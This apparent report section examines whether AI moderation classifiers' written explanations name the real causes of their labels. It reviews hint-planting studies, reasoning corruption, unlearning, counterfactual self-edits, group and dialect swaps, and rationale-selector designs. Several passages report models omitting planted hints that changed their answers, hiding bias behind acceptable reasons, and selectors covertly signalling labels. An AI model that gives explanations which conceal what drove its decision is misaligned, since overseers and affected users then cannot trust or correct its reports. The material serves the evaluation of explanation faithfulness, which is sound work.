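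The researchers tested how closely the rationales match the verdicts. In every example they evaluated, the rationale explicitly supported the verdict that followed. They then trained a simple classifier to predict READER's verdict from the rationale alone. It was right 99.97% of the time, and 99.82% after they removed the words "AI" and "human" from the rationales.

Su and colleagues conclude that the rationales are "not merely decorative output fields". They add that the test measures how well the rationales predict the verdict and align with it. The test can't show that the stated reasons led to READER's verdict, because a rationale written to fit a verdict would predict it just as well.

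Suppose a system tosses a coin to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text, then asks a language model to justify the result. The justification might praise the text's spontaneity and personal voice if the coin lands on "human", or complain about generic phrasing and mechanical transitions if it lands on "AI". Even with the words "human" and "AI" removed, a reader could predict the verdict from the justification almost perfectly, although neither the text nor the justification influenced the verdict.

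READER's verdict isn't random, and it writes the rationale first, so the rationale could influence the verdict. But an "AI" verdict may in effect be fixed before READER starts the rationale, which then just argues for it. The verdict would be equally easy to predict in both cases.

The training data also guarantees a close match between explanation and label. GPT-5 chose its own label for each text, and Su and colleagues kept its rationale only if the label was correct and the output had the required format. The examples therefore taught READER to follow an argument for "human" with the verdict "human", whether or not that argument was GPT-5's real reason for choosing the label.

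READER's results without a rationale are more informative. When Su and colleagues asked for the verdict alone, accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 95.3% when READER reasoned first. Even if the errors in the two cases (5.7% and 4.7% of the texts) never overlapped, only 10.4% of the verdicts could differ, so at least 89.6% were the same either way. For those texts, READER didn't need to write a rationale to reach its verdict. Before reinforcement learning, the rationale had mattered more, raising accuracy from 71.0% to 81.2%.

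The close match between rationale and verdict does not help a reader spot mistakes. On the texts that READER got wrong, the simple classifier still predicted READER's verdict from the rationale 97.8% of the time with the label words removed. A teacher who received a false accusation against a student would also receive a rationale that clearly supports it.

Two of the paper's examples suggest a better check. READER correctly judged a short story about a holiday in Florida to be human and a film review to be AI-written. It cited the story's conversational style and the review's conversational tone as reasons. The same feature may well support different verdicts depending on the rest of the text, but a reader can't learn from either rationale how READER treats conversational writing. Each rationale fits its own verdict, so checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Collecting the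 reasons cited for each verdict across a few hundred texts would show whether READER often cites the same feature for opposite verdicts.

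## Testing whether the explanation names what caused the decision

To find out what produced a label, a tester has to change the input or the model's reasoning and run the model again. The tester can delete the words the explanation quotes, but only if it quotes any. Four other tests also work on free-text rationales. The tester can plant an influence in the input, alter the model's reasoning, ask the model for an edit that would flip its own label, or swap one detail of the text, such as the group it mentions.

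Nearly all the published results come from other tasks, mostly exam questions and film reviews, so the methods transfer to moderation more easily than the reported percentages do.

### Planting an influence

Suppose a guard model labels the post "Immigrants opened a bakery on our street" harmless. A tester resubmits the post with an added line, "A senior moderator has marked this post as hate speech." If the label switches to "hate speech", and the model gives consistent labels when the input is unchanged, the added line caused the switch. An explanation that cites an implication that immigrants are displacing local businesses, but doesn't mention the moderator, leaves out the cause of the decision.

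Such a failure proves that the explanation omits something that changed the label. A pass doesn't prove that the explanation is complete, because it can mention the planted line and still omit other influences.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers but didn't appear in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) then planted six types of hint in exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning made a model use hints more, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A guard model trained by rewarding only the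 correct label may likewise leave the real causes of its decisions out of its explanations.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted only cases where the model switched to that answer. There were 10,276 such cases across the five kinds of hint in the table. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. A second procedure searched for keywords such as "professor said" and passed the remaining cases to three other language models.

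| Hint | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
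| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The rates for individual models, as judged by Claude, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a relative of gpt-oss-safeguard, reached 84.9%.

These figures aren't comparable with those from 2025, although they look much better. DeepSeek-R1 is in both sets, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the rise to more explicit hints, a broader definition of what counts as a mention, and possible updates to the model. The professor row also shows how much the results depend on the judge, since reasoning can mention an influence and still present the answer as independently reached. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude found that it relied on the professor's view in only about half of the cases.

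The result depends even more on whether the tester reads the reasoning or the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. Across the 12 models, the averages were about 87.5% for reasoning texts and 28.6% for final answers. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reports that only the reasoning mentioned the hint in 55.4% of cases. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to add an explanation. Either way, a platform that keeps the final explanation but discards the reasoning may lose the only text that mentions the cause.

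### When an omission matters

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that this test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A short text can't list everything that affected a large model's answer. In the paper's experiments on three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful in every setting. But replacing those texts with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. So the reasoning had affected some of the answers, even though it didn't mention the hint.

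Their causal analysis suggests that this can happen when the hint changes the reasoning, which then changes the answer. In the bakery example, the senior moderator's verdict might lead the guard model to read the post as a complaint about displaced businesses, and that reading might then produce the label. The explanation would describe a real step in the decision but omit the verdict that led to it.

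Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try repeatedly. With 16 attempts, Google's gemma-3-4b produced at least one text that mentioned the professor nearly 90% of the time. A 13% chance of a mention on each attempt would be enough to produce that result (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A user whose post is removed gets one explanation, so the chance per attempt matters more for moderation. Extra attempts hardly helped with hints in the metadata or in the formatting of the examples.

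The objection is right that an omission can be harmless. If capital letters raise the score of "IMMIGRANTS ARE PARASITES" from 0.93 to 0.95, no moderator needs to know. An omission matters when the missing influence changed the label and the policy gives it no role. The senior moderator's opinion meets both conditions. It changed the label of a post that breaks no rule with or without the added line, and calling the explanation "incomplete" wouldn't help the post's author.

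### Changing the reasoning

Another test is to keep the post the same and change the model's reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or paraphrased them, then let the models answer. How much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied widely between tasks.

If a guard model writes out its reasoning before it labels a post, the tester might replace its reasoning about "Immigrants are parasites" with an argument that the post describes insects. If the label changes to "harmless", the reasoning affects the label; if it stays the same, the model can reach that label without its original reasoning. The LR-GUARD experiment works on the same principle but swaps the model's hidden states, which are numerical, instead of written reasoning.

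*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness in both results. A model may reconstruct deleted reasoning internally, so an unchanged label doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant. A model may also follow a planted mistake simply because it is there, so a changed label doesn't prove that the original text reflected how the model decides.

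Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on a sentence in its reasoning by removing that sentence's information from the model itself. They train the model until the sentence becomes much less likely, then ask the original question again and have the model answer directly, without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, it depended on what the sentence expressed. They repeat this for every sentence, each time starting from the original model.

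Tutek and colleagues also check whether the training damaged the model. On one set of science questions, the training reduced the probability of the targeted sentences by 43% on average for Llama 3 8B. The model still gave the same answers to 98.3% of other questions from the set, and its score on a general exam barely changed, from 63.9% to 63.8%.

Removing key sentences frequently changed the answers of the four models in the study. When an answer didn't change, the training may have missed the relevant information, the model may have had another way to reach the same answer, or the sentence may have had nothing to do with the decision. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower limit on how often the reasoning is faithful. People asked about the sentences that mattered most to the models didn't find them plausible as explanations.

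Unlearning has an advantage over the original tests for moderation because it can test whether the model depends on the knowledge in an explanation even when the explanation was written after the label. Cutting or corrupting such an explanation would prove nothing. Unlearning works best for coded language. If an explanation says that "ginger" is an insult aimed at people with red hair, the tester can remove that knowledge and see whether the model still flags the post. The method works much less well for an explanation like "the post compares immigrants to parasites", which mostly restates what the model can still read in the post. It also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to test most commercial services.

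### Asking for the edit that would flip the label

A tester can also ask the model to rewrite a text it has labelled, with as few changes as possible, so that it would get the opposite label. The tester then submits the rewritten text in a new conversation. If the label flips, the model predicted its own behaviour correctly for that edit. Otherwise, it was wrong about what would change its label.

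*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three small models with food recalls and film reviews. It found that such edits could be faithful and close to the original, but each one needed checking.

The new conversation is essential. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models with and without the earlier exchange in view. One task was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. On this task, Llama 3.3 70B gave the intended answer for 67% of its edited descriptions in a new conversation, and for 99% when it could still see its first answer and the request for an edit. Mathematics problems were much harder. When asked to change a problem so that the answer became 25, a Llama model wrote one whose correct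 answer was 22, and then answered 26.

A successful flip may still reveal little about why the model made its decision. Rewriting "Immigrants are parasites" as "What lovely weather" makes it harmless, but doesn't show which word mattered. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this problem with simple tables containing every possible combination of a few features, such as age and education. This let them have each model label every combination and then look up the smallest change that would have flipped the label.

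When researchers asked the seven models for an edit that would flip the prediction of someone's income, the models succeeded 97% of the time on average, but they usually changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the data in 46% of cases when asked to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change instead, success on the income task fell to 36% because the models changed too little. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest working change only 15% of the time, even when asked for it.

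The newest study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), reports more favourable results. It tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. With a plain request, Llama's edits flipped its own verdict on 3% of the film reviews at 1 billion parameters, 80% at 8 billion and 82% at 70 billion. The figure for the largest Qwen model was 94%. Each doubling in model size was associated with about 12 percentage points more flips.

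This doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues, who found no clear link with general ability but used a much more demanding test. A review usually has many words that can be reversed. In an example from the paper's prompts, "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". That edit flips the label, but it doesn't show whether changing "dull" alone would have been enough. Very small models may also fail because they can't write a suitable edit, which is a different fault from misidentifying what caused their decisions.

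Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models list the decisive words first and then change only those. In 15 of 20 comparisons, this method's edits best matched the words people had marked as evidence. But compared with the plain request, it raised the flip rate in 11 of the 20 and lowered it in nine. The edits looked more like human reasoning but were not reliably better guides to the models' behaviour.

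For moderation, the most practical use of the test is checking advice before a user sees it. If the explanation suggests "Immigrants are my neighbours" as an acceptable version, the platform can run that sentence through the classifier. If the classifier flags it too, the comparison with parasites wasn't needed for the flag, and a user who followed the advice would still be flagged.

### Swapping the group

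Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, change one detail of a text at a time and compare its effect on the model's decision with how often the model's explanations cite it. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time and cited her skills and age. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

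The full method uses three quantities:

effect = average difference between the model's answers to the changed text and to the original

mention rate = average share of explanations that present the detail as a reason

faithfulness = correlation between effect and mention rate across all the details in a text

The "difference" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The correlation is 1 if the mention rate rises in step with the effect, and negative if the explanations mostly cite details that had little effect.

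One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, or that this can't be determined. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Detail | Effect | Mention rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
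| Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The correlation for these three pairs is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical method also uses the other questions. Their estimate is very uncertain, with a range from −0.92 to 0.28.

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about income, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. The mention of a social group had made the model cautious, probably because of its safety training, but its explanations didn't mention this. A guard model could similarly be more likely to flag a post that names a group, but give a different reason in its explanation.

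Over 30 such questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure of the order. On medical questions, the scores were between 0.30 and 0.50. Matton and colleagues warn against choosing a model by its score alone. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social questions, but its explanations more often hid a bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid excessive caution. Telling models in the prompt to avoid stereotypes didn't make their explanations more faithful.

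The same method would work for moderation, except that the policy already specifies which details should matter. The table is based on a hypothetical policy that protects nationality and immigration status but not professions.

| Original post | Changed post | Should the label change? | What it means if the classifier does the opposite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Immigrants are parasites" | "Germans are parasites" | No | It protects one group more than another |
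| "Immigrants are parasites" | "Artists are parasites" | Yes | It reacts to the insult and ignores the list of protected groups |
| "Immigrants opened a bakery on our street" | "Artists opened a bakery on our street" | No | The group's name is enough to trigger a flag |
| "My brother be working late" | "My brother is usually working late" | No | The dialect affects the score |

Mention rates can overstate how often explanations disclose a group's influence on the decision. A structured explanation has a field for the target, so it names immigrants every time. The entry "Target: immigrants" identifies who is under attack, but readers can't tell from it that the classifier would have accepted the same insult about Germans. The tester should therefore compare the two decisions as well as their explanations. If the classifier flags the post about immigrants under the rule on dehumanising comparisons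 but clears the one about Germans, that rule can't be the whole reason, since it covers both.

### The same post in another dialect

The last pair in the table differs only in grammar. In African American English, "be working" describes something that happens regularly. No policy forbids it, but classifiers have long treated the dialect as a sign of abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence. In a 2019 paper separate from *Social Bias Frames*, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same kind of bias that year in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

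Much of this comes from the training labels. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. So dialect had influenced people's judgements too, and a classifier trained on those judgements would learn to repeat it.

Identity terms and reclaimed slurs cause similar errors. Sabadin and colleagues cite HateCheck, a 2021 test suite with pairs of sentences that use the same word, once in an attack and once harmlessly. Four systems, two of them commercial, correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. The same systems correctly classified almost all harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", so the problem was specific to words that particular communities use among themselves.

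There is less evidence on current models. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two recent multilingual guard models, on hateful sentences and harmless look-alikes in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than individual native speakers at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. This shows that the surface of a text still misleads guard models, though the experiment compared languages, not dialects of English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) does examine a dialect, and finds that language models systematically favour standard English even when the user writes in African American English. However, favouring standard English is different from flagging the dialect as abuse.

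No published study seems to have checked whether a classifier's explanations mention dialect, but they probably almost never do. None of the annotation schemes for hate speech described so far has a field for dialect, and people who call a tweet offensive partly because of its grammar are unlikely to give that as their reason. A model trained on their labels and explanations would learn their bias, but it would also learn to give a more acceptable reason for its decisions.

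A tester would take harmless posts by speakers of African American English, write standard English versions with the same meaning, and run both through a guard model that explains its decisions. When the model flags only the dialect version, the tester would check whether its explanation mentions how the post was written. The tester should start with real posts because, as *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* notes, most benchmarks automatically translate standard English into the dialect, which understates the effect. Speakers of the dialect should check the pairs, because if a translation also softened the tone, either change could explain the difference in flags.

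### Studies of toxicity explanations

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) study explanations of toxicity in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*. In an earlier version, they called their measure "human-aligned faithfulness", but they now distinguish it from faithfulness. They are right to do so, because they question a model about its reasons without testing whether those reasons affected its decision.

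Three Llama models and one from Mistral first judged whether texts from five datasets, including HateXplain, were toxic, and listed their reasons. Each model was then shown its own reasons and asked whether it needed more. Llama 3.3 70B answered that it needed no more in over 90% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B said its reasons were sufficient for about 40% to 60% of the texts, but supplied more at least 80% of the time. Ministral 8B called its reasons sufficient only three times across all the datasets, and often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

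Next, the researchers tested individual reasons. If a model had called a text toxic, they showed it one reason at a time and asked whether that reason was enough. If it had called the text harmless, they left out one reason at a time and asked whether anything was missing. They thought an ideal model would answer yes in both cases, because a single violation makes a text toxic, while a harmless text must have none. All the models did poorly. On HateXplain, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.37 out of 1 for treating single reasons as sufficient, and the 70B model scored 0.12.

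That ideal doesn't fit a policy like PLEAD's, where a post breaks a rule only if it fills every slot. It takes several reasons to condemn "Immigrants are parasites", but a single unfilled slot is reason enough to clear "Artists are parasites". A model that applied the policy perfectly could therefore score badly. The responses to the simpler question about the whole list are more informative, because a model that answers that its reasons are sufficient and then adds more is inconsistent under any policy.

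This leaves very little causal evidence about written moderation explanations. Neither HateXScore nor ConsisGuard tests whether the argument in an explanation determined the decision.

### Which case a moderation decision resembles

Reasoning text tends to be more informative when a model needs it to get the answer. For example, a model that can't multiply two long numbers in one step has to write down the intermediate results, and a mistake in them will usually make the answer wrong. If a model can answer without intermediate steps, it can write almost anything before giving the answer. This would help explain why Lanham and colleagues found such large differences between tasks.

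Most short moderation decisions seem easy enough for a model to make without written reasoning. For example, a classifier that returns only a label can recognise "Immigrants are parasites" as hate speech. Written reasoning didn't reliably make ARBITER more accurate, and READER rarely needed it. An explanation the model doesn't need may still give the real reasons for the decision, but it can also be wrong without making the label wrong.

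Some decisions are closer to the multiplication. Suppose a platform has an unusual list of protected groups and a rule with an exception for counter speech, and the target and the insult are far apart in a long post. A model that has never seen the policy before may have to work through the conditions in writing. Its reasoning is then more likely to show the mistake behind a wrong decision, such as treating journalists as protected when the policy doesn't list them.

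A platform can test whether a classifier's written reasoning affects its decisions by running the same posts with the reasoning switched on and off. If the label changes, the reasoning made a difference, and corrupting individual steps can show which ones mattered. If the label stays the same, the reasoning may have played no part in the decision, so it is more useful to change the post itself by swapping the group, the insult or the dialect.

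## Making the stated grounds determine the decision

Developers can also build a classifier that must base its decision on its explanation, instead of testing afterwards whether the explanation names the cause. Either a fixed rule computes the label from the fields of a structured explanation, or a model chooses the label after seeing only the quoted evidence. Both designs rule out some unfaithful explanations, but neither shows how the classifier filled in the fields or chose the quotes.

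### A rule applied to the fields

In the simplest version, a language model fills in the fields and one line of ordinary code computes the label:

violation = target AND protected characteristic AND dehumanising comparison

Calabrese and colleagues' model for PLEAD derives its labels this way. Anyone can read the code and see that the fields determined the label. When a moderator corrects a field, the label updates automatically. If the software looks up protected groups in a list, the platform can also change its policy by editing the list, without retraining the model.

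This guarantee covers only the last step. A neural network still fills in the fields, and the output doesn't show why it chose those entries. If the network has learned that posts about immigrants usually contain an insult, it might tag "opened a bakery" as a dehumanising comparison, and the code would correctly compute a violation from a false entry. A moderator would spot that mistake immediately. But if the network recognised the comparison in "Immigrants are parasites" and missed it in "Germans are parasites", each explanation would fit its label, and a moderator would notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two decisions.

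Errors in the fields also accumulate. Suppose the network is right 90% of the time about whether each of the three elements is present, and its errors are independent. It gets all three right for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of posts. A post that breaks the rule contains all three elements, so the software misses the other 27% of violations. To catch 90% of them, the network would have to be right about each element 96.5% of the time. An exception for counter speech adds a fourth field, which lowers the 73% to 66%.

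The software does better on harmless posts. It flags "Artists are parasites" only if the network finds the target and the comparison and wrongly reports a protected characteristic, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8% of the time. The label is right in the other 92% of such cases, but all the fields are right in only 73%. In 19% of cases, then, the label is correct but the explanation is faulty, and a test that checks only labels would miss the fault.

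Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a confusing post can cause several. All three fields would be right for 90% of posts if the errors always occurred together, and for 70% if they never did. On PLEAD, the design was somewhat less accurate than a classifier that returned only a label.

### Deciding from selected words alone

Another way to tie a decision to its grounds is to hide the rest of the post. One model, the selector, picks out some of the words, and a second model, the predictor, chooses the label from those words alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained the two together to minimise this cost:

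cost = prediction error + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × switches between selected and unselected words

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training favours short selections and unbroken phrases, respectively. In "Immigrants are parasites", selecting "are parasites" is penalised for two words and one switch between unselected and selected words, while selecting "Immigrants" and "parasites" is penalised for two words and two switches.

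The selector learns which words to choose from the prediction error, so nobody has to mark evidence in the training data. Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other qualities. For a five-star appearance rating, one suitable selection is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". About 96% of the words their best model selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that chose words by attention weight.

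Training two models together is unstable, so Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, separated the steps. They train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it only to score each word's importance. A second classifier then learns to predict the label from just the highest-scoring words or passage. The table compares the second classifier's best F1 scores with those of a classifier given the full texts.

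| Task | Average length | Share of text selected | F1, full text | F1, selection only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 17 words | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news items | 30 words | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 349 words | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 728 words | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 297 words | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

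The loss was largest for the shortest texts, which are closest in length to social media posts. A fifth of a 17-word sentence is about three words. In long film reviews, though, the verdict is clear from almost any passage. People who saw only a randomly chosen passage labelled 84% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92% for a passage the method had selected.

Jain and colleagues call the selected passages faithful by construction because the final classifier saw nothing else. They concede that it is hard to tell why the method selected a particular passage.

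### When the selection gives away the label

The selector reads the whole post, so it can decide the label before the predictor sees anything. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. An opaque classifier reads a review and decides whether it is positive. The selector then passes on the first word if the review is positive and the first two words if it is negative, so the predictor only has to count the words to get the label.

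In a moderation system, the selector could pass the predictor "Immigrants" for a hateful post and "Immigrants opened" for a harmless one. The formal guarantee would hold, because the predictor would still have seen only the selected words, but those words would not explain the decision. A moderator would soon become suspicious of such selections, so Zheng and colleagues add a version in which the selector passes on the most positive or most negative words, depending on the opaque classifier's decision. These selections look sensible but are no more informative about the decision than the first kind.

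Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar case in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. A model reads the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" and wrongly labels it negative. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and replacing the word with "Hawaii" would change the label to positive. But the selector was also rewarded in training for selections that resemble human explanations, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason. It therefore passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which returns "negative". A developer who reads the explanation would conclude that the model gives too much weight to "disappointed" and wouldn't look for a bias against a country.

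These examples are hypothetical, but there is evidence that real selections also carry hidden information. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a model to predict decisions from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On film reviews, it scored 69% for the design by Lei and colleagues and 54% for the one by Jain and colleagues, where guessing would give 50%. On news items with four possible topics, it scored 41% and 35%, against 25% for guessing. The positions therefore contained information about the label, though this doesn't prove that the predictors used it. The lower scores for Jain and colleagues' design, which trains the parts separately, suggest that separate training reduces the problem without removing it.

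Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025; not the GuardReasoner team) found in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a predictor can learn from selections with almost no relevant content. They trained a selector to pick 10% of each beer review without rewarding it for useful choices. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests they contained little sentiment. The first predictor did not generalise well to new reviews, and some of its 95% accuracy may be ordinary memorisation. But if the selector then learns from this predictor's feedback, training can strengthen an accidental pattern. In one example, the only text a trained model selected as evidence for a positive rating was a full stop.

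A selector's choices can also be hard to predict when the label stays the same. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film reviews with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". When the label didn't change, the selected words still changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for another. They also showed graduate students with machine learning experience ten examples of a model's selections and asked them to match further selections to sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, about the same as guessing. An author who swapped one harmless word could therefore receive different quoted evidence for the same decision.

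### Attempts to close the gap

Some researchers look for the hidden signal directly. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) found that selectors signaled the label in most cases, usually through the position of the selected text. The researchers compared the positions of the selections for each label and discarded versions of the model in which the positions differed too much between labels. A platform could easily run the same check, but the check would miss signals in the choice of words.

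Liu and colleagues (2025) add a third model, the attacker, which searches each text for words that make the predictor choose the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review and get a positive prediction. Training then pushes the predictor towards equal probabilities for both labels when it is given the attacker's words. On beer reviews, this lowered the attacker's success rate to about 50%. Adding the attacker to the standard design improved agreement with human evidence in all nine settings, in one case raising F1 from 48.8% to 57.8%.

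The method works against patterns that have nothing to do with the label. It doesn't solve the "Iran" case, because "disappointed" is more common in negative reviews. The predictor should learn from that word, and Liu and colleagues show that it still can after their training.

Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, address a related fault. When the selector and predictor train together, the predictor may adapt to a poor selection, which then reinforces that selection. They avoid this by generating many candidate selectors, training a new predictor for each while the selector stays fixed, and combining and altering the best candidates. On a hate speech dataset, they report better selections than competing methods and comparable classification performance. But a selector can still score well if its selection merely signals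 the label to the predictor, so the method doesn't rule out a selector that makes the decision itself.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating the selected words as evidence for a decision already made, and giving up the claim that they caused it. In their design, the predictor first decides from the full text. The selector then looks for words from which the same predictor reaches the same decision, and the system checks that it does.

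The invented classifier that scored "Immigrants are parasites" at 0.93 shows how this check can expose a fault. It scored "are parasites" alone at only 0.12, so an explanation quoting those words would fail. It scored "Immigrants" alone at 0.90, so an explanation quoting that word would pass and reveal the fault. But the check can miss the same fault in a classifier that reacts strongly to either part. "Are parasites" would then pass, and the explanation would not reveal that the classifier also flags every post containing "Immigrants".

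### A vocabulary and a language model

Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, combine a fixed rule with explanations from language models. Their system looks for hate speech in English, French and Greek in two ways:

- The vocabulary pipeline searches the text for derogatory terms from a list based on Wiktionary, with 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Each entry describes the term's offensive and harmless meanings. A language model reads the description and decides which meaning applies.
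- The open pipeline gives a language model a definition of hate speech and a list of characteristics, and asks whether the text attacks anyone because of one of them.

The system flags a text if either pipeline flags it. If both do, a language model merges their explanations. The list of characteristics includes occupation, so the system could treat "Artists are parasites" as hate speech, although PLEAD's policy allows it.

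The researchers tested the system on 1,600 tweets, each labelled by three of 18 volunteers from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the language model, scored against the majority label. Precision is the share of flags that were correct.

| | Precision, English | Recall, English | Precision, Greek | Recall, Greek |
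| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary pipeline | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Open pipeline | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Either | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

In English, adding the vocabulary raised recall by 13 percentage points and barely reduced precision. It also makes part of the explanation checkable. If the vocabulary pipeline flags a post, the post contains a listed term, and anyone can look up its entry, but the model's judgement of how the author meant the term remains opaque.

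The rest of the explanation comes after the decision. The open pipeline's prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. The vocabulary pipeline's prompt has the model work out the term's meaning before the verdict, but then requires a separate explanation that must not refer to the earlier steps. The user therefore doesn't see the only written reasoning that could have influenced the verdict. Merging the two pipelines' explanations loses more information, because it hides the fact that each pipeline flagged the post on its own. A field recording which pipelines flagged the post would be easy to add and certain to be accurate.

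The volunteers also rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for fluency and for content, meaning how well it reflects why the text is hate speech. With Claude, the average content ratings were 4.24 in English, 4.45 in French and 3.35 in Greek, and the average fluency ratings were 4.66, 4.65 and 4.12. The content rating measures plausibility, and the question has no good answer when the system has flagged a harmless text by mistake. A quarter of the Greek flags were wrong, so some of the low ratings in Greek reflect wrong decisions more than bad writing.

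Liartis and colleagues observed that explanations for misclassified texts tended to contain extra information supporting the decision, some of it irrelevant or excessive. Volunteers also commented that explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was. One would expect this from a model that writes the label "hate speech" first and then generates an explanation to support it.

The evidence for this pattern is mostly qualitative, since the paper doesn't compare ratings for right and wrong flags. "Irrelevant information" made up 55% of the complaints about Claude's explanations in Greek and 18% in French, where only 4% of flags were wrong. But the share was 53% in English, where 8% of flags were wrong, so the error rate can't fully explain the differences. If the pattern is real, moderators could treat a padded explanation as a reason to recheck the flag.

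### Is a reason that can be checked enough?

One could object that most users don't need a system whose stated grounds determine its decisions. Someone who appeals a removal needs a reason she can compare with the post and the rule. A court's written judgment serves the same purpose. The judge may have made up her mind before she wrote it, but the appeal court examines whether the facts and the law support the ruling and doesn't try to reconstruct her thoughts. Similarly, under the looser reading of Article 17, a platform relies on the grounds it is prepared to defend.

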